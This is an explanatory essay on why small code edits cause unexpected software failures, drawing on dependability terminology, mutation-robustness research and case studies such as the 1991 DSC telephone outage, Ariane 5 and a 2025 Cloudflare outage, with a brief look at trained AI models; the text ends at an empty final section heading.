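# Why small software changes cause unexpected failures, and how design can limit them in programs and AI systems

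## What a program, a change and a failure are

Programs keep changing after people start using them. Programmers correct mistakes, add features and adapt old code to new machines, and most of their edits do what they intended. Some edits also disrupt parts of the program that nobody touched, sometimes days or years later, and the length of an edit does not reliably predict how much trouble it can cause. Software engineers have tried for half a century to explain why, and have proposed design rules that make the effects of a change easier to foresee. The same problem now occurs in another form in AI models, which get their behaviour from data rather than written instructions.

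### One deleted line

Suppose that a hospital pharmacy that never closes uses a small program to manage its queue. A customer presses a button, a machine prints a numbered ticket, and a screen above the counter shows whose turn it is. A *program* is a list of instructions that a computer carries out exactly as written. Its *input* is whatever reaches it from outside while it runs, here the button presses. Its *state* is all the information it holds at a given moment, and its next step depends on that information. The queue program's state is little more than two numbers, those of the latest ticket and the ticket now at the counter.

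The program has two *modules*, parts that a programmer can write and change separately. One counts and prints tickets, and the other drives the screen. A module's *interface* is what its author promises other modules' authors about its behaviour. The screen module's author promised that it would show any number it was given. She allowed for only three digits, however, and never wrote that limit down. Three digits seemed ample because the count went back to zero every midnight and the pharmacy serves about 150 people a day.

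The midnight reset annoys people because someone who arrives at five to midnight may hold ticket 150 while the next customer holds ticket 1, and the two argue about who comes first. So a second programmer deletes the line that sets the count to zero. His tests print twenty tickets, move the clock past midnight and confirm that the next ticket is number 21. The new version goes live in the first minutes of a Monday. The following Sunday afternoon, the machine prints ticket 1,000. When that customer's turn comes twenty minutes later, the screen shows 000 and nobody steps forward. The staff restart the program, which resets the count to one, and it works for another six days.

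A *specification* states what a program must do, which gives people a standard for judging its behaviour. The queue program's specification might require the screen to show a customer's number when that customer's turn comes. The *failure* is the event on Sunday afternoon when the screen does something else. The *fault* is the defect that caused the failure, and it had been in the program since Monday. Because the screen worked under the old version, this is also a *regression*, which means that something that worked before a change no longer works after it.

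In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined several of these words in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, trying to set down the minimum that specialists could agree on. They placed *error* between fault and failure, and defined it as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. In the pharmacy, the fault lay dormant from Monday until Sunday, when the thousandth ticket activated it and put a number in memory that the screen could not show. That error stayed there for twenty minutes before it caused a failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the damaged value or never needs it.

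Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. The qualification is justified, because an inquiry could blame either of the two programmers, or the sentence missing from the interface. The three-digit screen was fine as long as the count went back to zero every night, and the new way of counting would be fine with a four-digit screen. Avižienis and colleagues also allow for faults in the specification itself. A program can meet every written requirement and still not do what it is for, and people may recognise this only from the consequences. They class maintenance, meaning every modification of a system in use, as a kind of development, so an edit to a running program can introduce any fault that its first author could have made.

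### Faults of design

Machine parts wear out: a fan blade breaks off or a capacitor bulges. The instructions in a program do not, so Rushby's *Critical System Properties* (1993) classifies all bugs as design faults. Even what engineers call software aging, such as memory slowly filling up in a program that runs for months, comes from faults introduced during development.

The blog post *Software Never Fails*, from Entropic Thoughts, defines "failure" more narrowly than most engineers would, as the moment when a working component stops working. It concludes that software never fails in this sense because it is pure design. One of its examples is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which burned up in 1999. One module expressed force in pounds, the rest of the craft used newtons, and no step converted between them. Nothing broke on the way to Mars. The mismatch was there at launch but had no visible effect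 until the craft had to enter orbit. The orbiter's software did fail under the wider definition of Avižienis and colleagues, which is closer to ordinary speech. The disagreement is only about the word, since under either definition the fault was in every copy of the program from the start.

For that last reason, adding a spare protects less well against software faults than against hardware faults. If two power supplies break down independently, each in one year out of ten, both will break down in the same year only about once in a hundred years. Entropic Thoughts does the same calculation for a database that is down in 20% of years, where a second copy seems to reduce that to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But one cause of the downtime is a software fault that fills the disk with log entries. Both copies run the same program and may well receive the same commands, so both disks can fill up together,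 and the 4% is too low. Similarly, a second queue machine in the pharmacy, connected to the same button, would show 000 at the same moment as the first.

Tests miss such faults because, according to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the development faults that remain in large, complex software become active only under complicated combinations of internal state and outside requests, which are rare and hard to reproduce. The thousandth ticket is a mild example, since the input was the same button press as the 999 before it and only the state had changed. Faults are also common. Entropic Thoughts offers a rule of thumb of one new bug for every 10 to 100 lines that a programmer writes, which would mean between 100 and 1,000 bugs in a first draft of 10,000 lines. This rule comes from memory of studies that the post does not name, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at most.

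### Safe, reliable and secure

Bernstein and Yuhas, in *Design for Trustworthiness*, call a software product or component *trustworthy* when it is safe, reliable and secure. In his slides *Trustworthy Systems Through Quantitative Software Engineering*, Bernstein says that safe software does no harm, reliable software does not crash or hang, and secure software cannot be hacked. No real system fully meets all three definitions, so they are goals more than thresholds. The properties are also separate, and a server can be insecure without crashing. For example, Heartbleed, a fault in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL that came to light in 2014, let an outsider read a server's memory by sending it a specially crafted request.

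Reliable software can be unsafe. The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, MCAS acted on a false reading. The program kept running and did what its designers had specified for that input, but the specification was wrong for the situation.

Software can also be safe but unreliable, sometimes by design. Rushby takes an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A protection program for a nuclear reactor compares several measurements with their limits, marks those beyond the limit as "tripped", and shuts the reactor down if certain combinations are tripped. The obvious way to write it is to mark every measurement as normal at first, then check each one and trip those that are too high. If something interrupts the program halfway, the measurements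 it has not checked still count as normal, and a reactor that should stop may keep running. The safer version starts with every measurement tripped and clears each one only after finding it within its limit. If something interrupts this version, the unchecked measurements stay tripped and the plant may shut down unnecessarily, perhaps often, which makes the program unreliable but harms nobody.

Leveson went much further in a February 2020 column in Communications of the ACM. She wrote that in the hundreds of software-related accidents she had seen in 40 years, the requirements were at fault every time, and none came from a wrong implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. If the requirements are at fault, a program can pass every test against its specification and still hurt people. Her claim is hard to refute because she also traces apparent errors in program logic to inadequate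 requirements. The Mars orbiter is a possible counterexample, since according to Entropic Thoughts the module that used pounds went against documented suggestions. To reconcile it with her claim, one would have to argue that those suggestions were not requirements.

Her column also describes safety as a property of the whole system and its surroundings, so it can disappear while the code stays the same. The Ariane 4 rocket's navigation software was safe in that rocket, but when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite.

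### Constraints on design

The reactor program holds the system in a safe condition and leaves that condition only on positive evidence. This rule is a *design constraint*, which limits builders' choices so that the behaviour of what they build is easier to predict. Bernstein separates requirements that provide capabilities from requirements that constrain the implementation, and counts trustworthiness among the constraints. Leveson similarly separates a system's goals from the limits on how it may reach them. Without such limits, a chemical plant can meet its production goal every day and still poison the neighbourhood.

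Constraints have drawbacks, as the pharmacy example shows on a small scale. One rule might require programmers to state the range of numbers each module accepts and to make the module reject all others. The second programmer could then have read about the limit of 999 before he deleted his line, but the first would have had to write down, and keep up to date, a fact that for years looked too trivial to mention. Another rule might require the program to restart every night, as in Bernstein's advice to "Run a program one day 365 times, not a year". *Software Rejuvenation* (Bernstein and Kintala, 2004) presents this technique as a design approach in its own right. The count would never come near 1,000, but it would go back to zero each night, and the argument at the counter that prompted the edit would return.

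### Written programs and trained models

In every case so far, a person wrote the faulty instructions. A *trained model* is also a program, but its behaviour depends on numerical *parameters* that an automatic procedure has fitted to data. The part that people write is general and fairly short. It turns the input into numbers, combines them with the parameters in a fixed pattern of arithmetic, and turns the result into an output. A language model's answer to a question about medicine depends on its parameters, and no line of the written code specifies it. Large models have many billions of parameters. *Training* is the procedure that sets their values. It starts from more or less arbitrary numbers. It then runs the model on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference, repeating these steps a great many times with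 further examples.

Developers can change such a model by *fine-tuning*, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. They can also leave the parameters alone and change the *prompt*, the text the model receives, which often combines a user's question with standing instructions from the company running the service. Both changes differ from deleting a line of code whose purpose a colleague could look up. Fine-tuning can change every parameter at once, and no written interface specifies which behaviour should stay the same. Failures are still fairly easy to recognise, but the faults behind them are harder to identify. In a post on Entropic Thoughts, a language model was asked for ten well-known software accidents and twice listed Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012. The post attributes the repetition to the architecture of language models, which may be right,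 but it identifies no line that anyone could correct.

The deleted line in the pharmacy leaves three questions open. The first is why small changes surprise even people who know a program well, which the software engineer David Parnas attributed partly to the discrete nature of software. The second is which design constraints reduce the surprises, and what drawbacks those constraints have. The third is how much of the answer still holds for a trained model, where a change may alter billions of numbers and nobody can tell by looking at any one of them what it is for.

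## Why a small difference in code can make a large difference in behaviour

Parnas gave his explanation when he resigned from a government panel on computing for the US Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. By June 1985 he had concluded that nobody could build trustworthy software for it, and he attached eight short essays to his resignation letter. The essay on why software is unreliable, which Parnas (1985) published in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, hardly mentions missiles and compares software with the products of older branches of engineering.

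### Smooth systems and stepped ones

Traditional engineering deals mostly with *analog* systems, which can be described by continuous functions, meaning functions whose output never jumps. When someone turns the volume knob of an old radio very slightly, the sound gets very slightly louder. According to Parnas, such a system can contain "no hidden surprises", because small changes in its inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in its outputs. An engineer who has measured the radio at two settings can therefore trust it to behave predictably at the settings in between, provided that every part stays within its normal operating range.

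Continuity alone does not fully justify this premise. It guarantees that the output will stay within any given tolerance if the change in the input is small enough, but that change may have to be minute. A pencil balanced on its point obeys continuous laws, yet a breath of air can determine which way it falls. The argument therefore also requires parts whose output does not change sharply when the input changes slightly, and the proviso about the operating range normally ensures this.

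*Discrete* systems move between separate states with nothing in between. Engineers built them long before computers, and Parnas says they managed because those systems had few states. For example, a lift controller with ten relays, each either on or off, has at most 2^10 = 1,024 states. Switching one relay may send the lift down instead of up, so the engineer cannot infer the lift's behaviour in one state from its behaviour in a neighbouring one, but she can test all 1,024.

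Computer hardware has far too many states to test exhaustively. A single kilobyte of memory consists of 8,192 cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, and the number of possible combinations has 2,467 digits. Manufacturers get round this by building the hardware from many copies of very small circuits, which they can test exhaustively. Parnas adds that design errors in hardware are exceptional and usually turn up in the parts that do not repeat.

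Software has an enormous number of states and little repetition. A programmer who needs the same calculation in two places normally writes it once and has the program run it twice, so most of the remaining lines differ from one another. There are too many states to test them all, and testing one part does not show that the others work, because they are not identical copies. Software's behaviour is also not continuous, so nobody can safely infer what happens between two tested cases. Parnas calls this a fundamental difference that better technology will not remove.

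Parnas recommends dividing a program into modules small enough to understand, but he still expects surprises because "the human mind is not able to fully comprehend the many conditions" that the interaction of the modules can produce. If a program has 20 modules and each can be in four situations, a reader can study all 80 situations one at a time, but they combine in 4^20 ways, or about 1.1 trillion. Most of those combinations are probably irrelevant or impossible, but somebody has to know which. Parnas bases this psychological claim on more than 20 years of research in software engineering, not on any measurement of what programmers can comprehend.

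### One character, one value

Parnas writes about changes in a system's inputs, but the same reasoning applies to changes in the program itself. If a radio designer replaces a resistor with one that is 1% larger, the radio will usually sound almost the same. Program text has no equivalent of a 1% change, since no symbol lies halfway between "less than" and "less than or equal to".

Suppose a delivery firm charges £4 for a parcel weighing less than 2,000 grams and £9 for one weighing 2,000 grams or more. Its program stores the weight as a 32-bit whole number, which can take 2^32 = 4,294,967,296 values. A programmer changes the comparison from `<` to `<=`. This one-character edit changes the price only at exactly 2,000 grams, from £9 to £4. A test that picks one of the possible weights at random has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of detecting the change, and a million such tests have a chance of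 about 0.023%.

The firm could instead try every weight, which would take about 72 minutes at a million tests per second. But if the price also depended on a second 32-bit number, such as the distance, there would be 2^64 pairs to try, and the same computer would need about 585,000 years. Good testers check boundaries, so one who knew about the limit would try a parcel of 2,000 grams. That works only if somebody remembers the limit, and in the pharmacy case nobody remembered that the screen stopped at 999.

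Customers who know the tariff may fill their parcels to exactly two kilograms, so the one value that a million random tests would almost certainly miss could come up every day. The length of the edit does not limit the harm at that value. Here the difference is £5 because of the two prices the firm set. If the comparison decided whether a valve should open, the same extra character could open it at the wrong moment.

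### Cars, bolts and chaos

Caulkins (2004), in *What Makes Software Special*, compares software with cars. An engine often makes odd noises for some time before it stops for good, and a car with old spark plugs loses power before it stops moving. Software tends to work one moment and fail the next, when nothing important seems to have changed. Caulkins adds that a successful test is a better guide to untested conditions for a car than for a program. A car that starts at 10 and at 30 degrees Fahrenheit will very probably start at 20, but a program that works with input sets 1 and 3 may still fail with set 2.

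Caulkins acknowledges that the comparison looks unfair, because temperature is a real scale and the numbers on the input sets are arbitrary labels. He replies that this difference is more or less his point. Many conditions that matter to a car, such as speed and load, vary smoothly, but many that matter to a program do not.

He also acknowledges exceptions. Bolts and pressurised vessels, including tyres, can fail catastrophically without warning, or at least seem to if nobody inspects them often. Even careful inspection may reveal little about certain composite materials, such as those in the tail fins of some Airbus aircraft. Conversely, an overloaded computer often slows down before it freezes. Sudden failure is therefore more typical of software, but not unique to it. A bolt, however, usually breaks after a physical process such as fatigue or corrosion that an engineer can study and sometimes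 measure, whereas nothing in the delivery firm's program weakens as parcels approach two kilograms.

Caulkins calls software "worse than chaotic". Chaos is easy to confuse with discontinuity, but in mathematics a chaotic system need not have any sudden jumps. For example, the rule x → 4x(1 − x), applied repeatedly to a number between 0 and 1, is chaotic but continuous. One application can at most quadruple the gap between two values. Over repeated applications the gap typically doubles each time, so two values that begin a millionth apart have no recognisable relation after about twenty steps. Starting them ten times closer together delays this by about three steps. In the delivery firm's comparison, the price jumps in a single step between 1,999 and 2,000, which are already neighbours, so choosing closer starting values cannot delay the jump. The comparison is discontinuous but not chaotic,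 because anyone who knows the limit can predict the price exactly.

The blog post *Software is Uniquely Chaotic* rightly includes unpredictability in its definition of chaos. A ball released at the top of a smooth hill is unstable but not chaotic, since the direction of the push determines where it ends up. The post classes software in general as chaotic because no method can predict the behaviour of every possible program, but that limit does not make each particular program unpredictable. If the pharmacy's queue starts one ticket higher, every later ticket is also just one higher, at least until the count passes 999. Programs that simulate the weather do behave chaotically, but most of the surprises that concern Parnas need only a jump in a place that nobody thought to check.

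### How often small changes do nothing

Random edits ruin software less often than all this may suggest. *Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2012) tested their effects on 22 programs with more than 150,000 lines of code in total. Fourteen were production software, including the search tool grep, and the others were research benchmarks and simple sorting programs. Each edit copied a random piece of code to another place, deleted one, or swapped two. The researchers edited both the statements that programmers write and the low-level instructions that the computer runs, making at least 200 variants for each kind of edit. They changed only code that the program's tests ran, since an edit anywhere else would have passed automatically.

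On average, 36.8% of the randomly edited variants still compiled (could be translated into a runnable program) and passed every test. The lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. The programs were surprisingly robust, but nearly two-thirds of the variants failed to compile or failed at least one test.

Schulte and colleagues counted a program's behaviour as unchanged if it still passed its tests, so weak tests could have inflated their result. On average, 26.7% of edits survived in the sorting programs, whose tests covered all the code, against 43.7% in the production software, whose tests covered much less. Weak tests probably explain part of that gap, but they don't explain why about a quarter of edits survived even the thorough tests. The researchers also inspected 35 surviving variants of one sorting program by hand and found that all of them still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only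 in the spaces they printed between numbers, ten made inconsequential changes to internal values, and six did some redundant work. These are legitimate alternatives for a program meant to print sorted numbers separated by spaces.

About a quarter of the variants of the same sorting program passed its normal tests, but 84.8% compiled and ran without crashing. More than half of the random edits therefore produced a program that ran to the end but gave a wrong answer.

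In *Correctness Attraction*, Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016) used a stricter check and a different kind of change. They left the code of ten Java programs, each 42 to 568 lines long, as it was, but altered one value once during each run, either by adding 1 to a whole number or by switching a value between "true" and "false". They chose programs whose output they could fully check for correctness, for example by decrypting an encrypted message and comparing it with the original. Trying every such change at every moment for a fixed set of inputs took 2,917,701 runs, and 67.76% of them still ended with a correct output.

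In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the experimenters had planted errors, and two out of three never became failures. Some disappeared because the program had several good ways to reach its result. Quicksort, for instance, sorts a list by picking one element to divide it around, and any element works. Other programs corrected their answer repeatedly, so after a disturbance they needed only one extra round. In a program that finds edges in images, an error made one pixel slightly too bright, and a later step that averaged neighbouring pixels removed the difference.

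Results varied widely between programs. When 1 was added to a number, the image program gave correct output 94% of the time, but MD5, which computes a short fingerprint of a text, did so only 29% of the time. Reversing a true-or-false value caused errors more often, because such values often determine which instructions run next. The ten programs then gave correct output 37% of the time on average, and three of them did so less than 1% of the time.

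These figures do not translate directly into a rate for edits, because a disturbance happens once, whereas an edited line acts every time the program reaches it. Danglot and colleagues also warn that their figures may be too high because of the inputs they used. In MD5, stopping a certain loop early seemed harmless in most runs when all the test texts were 100 characters long, but it broke the result with a text of 10,000 characters. The pharmacy programmer made a similar mistake when he tested his edit with twenty tickets.

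### Where disturbances disappear

Langdon, at University College London, has studied how such disturbances die out inside a program. In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (2022), he tested programs that a computer had bred by random variation and selection, each made of small, deeply nested calculations. He replaced an intermediate result with a random value 9,743,720 times, and 99.7% of the final test outputs were the same as without the disturbance.

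The chance that a disturbance reached the output fell exponentially with the number of levels above it, at a rate between e^(−depth/3) and e^(−depth/5). By that formula, a disturbance ten levels down has a 4% to 14% chance of reaching the output, and one thirty levels down has a chance between 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 400. In one example that Langdon draws, adding 1 to a value at the bottom changes the input of the function directly above but not its result, so nothing further up can be affected.

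Programs that people write are rarely nested so deeply, and the results for them are less extreme. In *Software is Not Fragile* (2017), Langdon and Petke tried all simple changes to the used parts of several C, C++ and CUDA programs. Up to 89% of the variants that compiled ran without error, though they did not necessarily give the right answer. In *Deep Mutations have Little Impact* (2024), Langdon tested an image-processing program written in C and found that more than 53% of the edited versions produced identical output. Apart from changes that the program itself detected as errors, almost none made more than 30 functions deep had any visible effect.

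Petke, Clark and Langdon (2021), in *Software Robustness*, propose a common explanation based on information. A disturbance can disappear only if some later part of the program discards information, and the more it discards, the more likely the disturbance is to disappear. The delivery firm's comparison, for example, receives one of 4.3 billion weights and passes on one of two prices. If a fault elsewhere in the program turns 1,400 grams into 1,401, the price is the same and the error disappears. If it turns 1,999 into 2,000, the customer pays £5 more.

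The comparison that makes the program jump at one value also makes it insensitive at nearly all the others. In an analog system, a small change usually has a small effect at every setting, so a few measurements are likely to reveal it. In the delivery program, the change has no effect at almost every value and its full effect at one, so a tester may see many correct results before the failure. The robustness that these experiments measured is therefore also a reason faults stay hidden. Langdon expects that deeply nested code will be difficult to handle with automatic tools that rely on testing.

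### What is left of the argument

Danglot and colleagues contrast their results with a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, that changing a single bit "can have the most drastic consequences". They conclude that correct behaviour is more like a ball resting in a basin than one balanced on a hilltop. That fairly describes the average run of their ten programs, and it refutes the common belief that any slip will wreck a program. It does not refute Dijkstra, who made no claim about how often a tiny change has such consequences. Nor does it restore what Parnas found missing. An engineer with a smooth, gentle system can assume that *every* small change is harmless, but a single exception makes that assumption unsafe.

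The share of small edits that are harmless is uncertain. Estimates from the experiments range from about a third to nearly all, depending on the program, the kind of change and the definition of "unchanged". The experiments also made changes at random or by exhaustive trial, whereas programmers choose lines that matter and edit them to change the program's behaviour. The share of programmers' edits with no unwanted effect could be higher or lower than any of these figures.

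There is good evidence that the size of a code change is a poor guide to its effect. Danglot and colleagues made the same change, adding 1, at 41 places in their 42-line quicksort program. It never spoiled the sorted list at 19 of those places, and it spoiled the list every time at three. The direction of a change can also determine whether a program fails. In a program that finds the longest sequence two texts have in common, making a table one row too small caused a failure in every run, while making it one row too large did no harm in any run because the extra row stayed empty.

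Even a long series of harmless trials is little help in predicting the next one. Danglot and colleagues give the example of a short loop that counts down from a starting number, drops the last two binary digits of each value and combines what is left. They tried starting numbers up to 100 and added 1 to the counter at each possible point. Of 4,950 runs, only five went wrong, and those began at 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63. Each of these numbers is one less than a power of two, so adding 1 gives it an extra binary digit, which then ends up in the result. The pattern is obvious to someone who knows what the loop does with the counter after the addition, but it can't be predicted from the size of the change.

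## How the effect of a change travels through hidden dependencies

If the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, it makes more sense to look at which other parts depend on what it changes. Programmers call this dependence *coupling*, the degree to which a change in one part of a system requires or causes a change in another. A *ripple effect* is a consequence of a change that appears in a part nobody edited. In the pharmacy, the programmer edited the module that counts tickets, and the ripple effect was a row of zeros on a screen whose code had not changed.

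When one module calls another by name, a programmer can find the coupling by searching the code for that name. But modules also depend on each other in ways that leave no such trace. Caulkins could see at a glance why his wife's bicycle pump did not fit his tyres, but he could see nothing to explain why his computer would not communicate with his printer. The settings that two programs share can also change at any moment, whereas an electric razor's plug has the same number of prongs whether the razor is on or off.

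### Five routes

The printer is an example of *shared state*. Caulkins describes how, after he opened a file on Linux that had been made with a German version of Word, he could not print an American document, even from another application. One program had changed settings that the others relied on. He points out that a user can experience such a failure even when every component does its own job correctly, at least in the narrow sense.

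Shared state can also delay a failure, which makes its cause harder to find. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) uses the term "diagnostic distance" for the number of state changes between the faulty instruction and the visible failure. Hatton and a colleague once spent three months, on and off, tracing a loss of accuracy to a single line in a package of more than 70,000. The line checked whether two decimal numbers were exactly equal, and the result could differ between computers.

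Programs can depend on each other's timing even if they never exchange messages. Suppose a shop's computer starts copying the day's orders into an archive at 1:00 a.m. and takes 20 minutes, and a second program adds up the archive at 1:30. A programmer then adds a useful check to the copying, which now takes 35 minutes. The second program adds up an incomplete archive and prints a total that looks normal but is too low. Nothing in either program's code specifies that the copying must finish first. *All Circuits are Busy Now* describes how closely timed pairs of messages shut down one telephone switch after another in the AT&T failure of 1990.

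Programs on the same computer also compete for *shared resources* such as memory and processor time. Candea's *Predictable Software* describes a version of the web server Apache that failed to release 80 bytes of memory whenever a request contained an empty line. At that rate, 12.5 million empty lines use up a gigabyte, and someone who sent them in bulk could crash the server within seconds. On one version of Linux, the shortage then exposed a fault in the operating system that froze the whole machine about half the time, stopping even programs that had nothing to do with the web.

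*Assumptions about input size* caused the pharmacy's failure. The harm can be much greater when an input is too long and the program writes the excess into memory that it uses for something else. Candea's example is the SQL Slammer worm, which sent Microsoft's database server a message longer than the server's programmers had allowed for. The extra characters overwrote part of the server's memory with the attacker's instructions, which sent copies of the worm to other machines. The estimated damage was more than $1 billion.

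The last route runs through *users who rely on undocumented behaviour*. Suppose the pharmacy's accountant writes down the last ticket number every evening and enters it as the number of customers served. This works while the count resets to zero at midnight, but after the edit, her figure for the second day is about 300 instead of 150. No interface guaranteed that ticket numbers would match daily customers, and the programmer had no way of knowing that anybody used them that way.

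Software engineers call the general pattern *Hyrum's law*, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. Once an interface has enough users, every behaviour they can observe will have somebody depending on it, whatever the interface's author promised. The law is based on experience rather than measurement and is probably an exaggeration if taken literally, but it explains why an author cannot tell which changes are safe by reading the interface. Candea likewise notes that programmers use modules in ways their designers had not envisioned, and that newcomers modify code they do not understand. Information hiding, which means keeping a module's inner workings out of sight, helps, but users can still notice how fast or in what order the module responds.

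### One wrong character in the telephone network

In 1991, American telephone companies relied on computers called signal transfer points to handle the messages needed to route calls. DSC Communications, a Texas company, made many of them. *Typo disrupted phone service to 12 million last summer* (Deseret News, 1991) reports that on 26 June, 5 million customers in and around Washington, D.C., lost service for eight hours and 3 million in the Los Angeles area lost it for three. Pittsburgh lost service for six hours on 1 July and three hours the next day, and San Francisco lost it for four minutes. AT&T expected its own switches to fail for no more than two hours in 40 years (Kuhn, 1997), and the Washington outage lasted four times that long.

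On 9 July, DSC's vice president Frank Perpiglia explained the failures to a House of Representatives subcommittee. Zubairi's *To Test or Not to Test the Software* reprints part of the Washington Post's report on the hearing. DSC had changed the software at one customer's request and, between December and April, had sent the new version to five of the seven regional telephone companies. DSC skipped the usual four months of testing "because the change was small". Perpiglia said the flaw was three wrong binary digits among millions of correct ones.

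Signal transfer points normally routed calls around minor faults, such as the loss of one circuit board. With the flawed software, they responded to such faults by sending floods of erroneous messages. These crowded out the messages that routed calls, and the systems shut down.

In November, DSC and Bell Communications Research published a more detailed explanation. A DSC employee had typed the numeral 6 instead of the letter D in a 23-character patch meant to correct an earlier mistake. This may well be the error that Perpiglia described. Programmers often write patches in hexadecimal notation, where each character stands for four binary digits, and D (1101) differs from 6 (0110) in three of them. The dates are harder to reconcile, because the November account places the patch after a field test in June. In that account only one character was wrong, although people who retell the story often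 speak of a few faulty lines, and the Post's article opens with three faulty instructions.

DSC had assumed that a small change could do only a little damage. Perpiglia said the company "felt" this, and neither account mentions a written analysis to support it. DSC's own engineers were in the best position to object, since they knew they were departing from their test procedure. However, the four months of testing might not have caught the error. If the April date is right, the flawed version may have been in service for two months or more before the first big outage.

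DSC sent about half a dozen engineers to each affected area while 200 people at headquarters searched for the error. On 4 July an automatic diagnostic feature narrowed the search to 200 lines of code, and staff found DSC's mistake the next day by reading those lines. The faulty line was a repair, which is not unusual. Hatton cites experiments in which one correction in seven was faulty.

To find out how common such outages were, Congress's audit office, the GAO, asked the main telephone companies about every interruption in 1990 and 1991 that affected at least 10,000 customers for 15 minutes or more. Its report, *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), lists 1,006 of them. Software problems caused only about a fifth, but these affected 37 million of the 69 million customers who lost service. One outage accounted for 21.7 million of those customers. Without it, the average software outage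 still affected about 78,000 customers, compared with 29,000 for the average hardware outage. Part of the difference is probably due to software faults that also disable backups running the same software. The companies supplied these figures, and GAO checked only some of them.

### The same code in a faster rocket

An instruction that nobody had edited led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 on 4 June 1996. The rocket used the navigation unit from the Ariane 4, with practically the same software, to measure its orientation and movement. It carried two of these units, one active and one as a backup.

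The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a function that aligned the inertial reference unit before launch and produced nothing useful afterwards. On Ariane 4, the function kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the crew could stop the countdown in its last seconds and resume without realigning the unit, which would take 45 minutes or more. A crew used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the developers kept it. The Board presumed that they considered it unwise to change software that worked well. They may therefore have left a dangerous function in place because they feared that changing it would cause problems elsewhere.

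The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, the number became too large and the conversion failed in the backup unit. The specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any such error, and it did. The active unit ran the same software and shut down about a twentieth of a second later.

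The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply, began to break up and destroyed itself. The alignment function would have switched off if the rocket had flown for another ten seconds.

The developers had found seven variables that could cause such a conversion error, and they protected four. They left the other three, including the velocity value, unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity and partly because they believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That belief was correct for the velocity value on Ariane 4. Partners at several levels of the project had agreed to the decision, but the Board found no justification for it in the source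 code and concluded that the volume of documentation had hidden it from outside reviewers. The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so the supplier had no reason to compare the new velocities with the old limit.

At least two groups could have discovered the problem. The supplier could have fed the unit simulated signals based on the planned flight path, and the Board was confident that this would have exposed the problem. The engineers who simulated whole flights had meant to include real navigation units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models, partly because the test signals could not match the precision of the real sensors. The Board accepted such arguments as technically valid but thought it risky to assume that a unit was sound because it had passed its own tests or flown on an earlier rocket. When investigators later ran the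 unit's software with the actual flight path, it failed in the same way.

The shutdown rule also depended on the assumption that errors come from random hardware damage, which would probably leave the backup intact. The Board attributed this to a "culture" in the Ariane programme and recommended treating software as faulty until the best available methods showed otherwise. *Ariane 501* (1996) lists the changes that the European Space Agency adopted, including switching the alignment function off after lift-off, no longer shutting the processor down, and testing the unit on real flight paths.

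### A permission change at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's network handles traffic between many websites and their visitors, and filters out attacks. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, its engineers changed the permissions on a database, partly so that they could set limits for each user and stop one person's bad query from affecting everyone else. Within half an hour, visitors to many of Cloudflare's customers' websites were seeing error pages.

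According to Cloudflare's (2025) account of the failure, a user who requested a list of a table's columns under the old permissions saw only those in a database called "default". The data was stored in underlying tables in a second database, and the new permissions made those tables visible too. The list was accurate, but it now contained the same columns twice.

A program used such a list to build a file for Cloudflare's bot detection every five minutes. The file named the *features*, or traits of a request, that a trained model uses to estimate whether the request comes from a person or an automated program. The program's query specified the table but not the database, so the duplicates went into the file, which then went to every machine in the network. The software on each machine reserved memory for at most 200 features, when about 60 were in use. It checked the number against the limit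 but could not continue if the number was too high, so it crashed. Doubling 60 gives only 120, and Cloudflare says that the rows "more than" doubled but does not explain how the total passed 200.

Some machines failed differently. Customers on an older version of the traffic software saw no error pages, but every request received a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. Elsewhere, tools that automatically attach debugging details to errors used so much processor time that they slowed other traffic, which is another example of a failure spreading through a shared resource.

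At first, the network also kept recovering and then failing again a few minutes later. The engineers were changing the database gradually, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it. The team suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, went down by coincidence. They stopped the bad files at 14:24, most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

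The broken assumption was that the list would include only the "default" database. Cloudflare refers to "assumptions made in the past" and does not mention any document that recorded this one. The only sign of it in the query was the lack of a condition restricting the results to that database. This is Hyrum's law inside a single company, since the query's author relied on something the database happened to do. The limit of 200, by contrast, was in the bot module's code, but an engineer working on database permissions had no obvious reason to read that code.

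Several people could have prevented the outage without understanding the whole chain. Those who changed the permissions could have searched for queries that read lists of columns, and the query's author could have specified the database in it. The bot module's programmers could have made it reject an oversized file and keep the previous one. They had apparently trusted the file because it came from Cloudflare. The company has since promised to check such files as strictly as input from users. A data file, rather than a change to a program, also triggered the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024.

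### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

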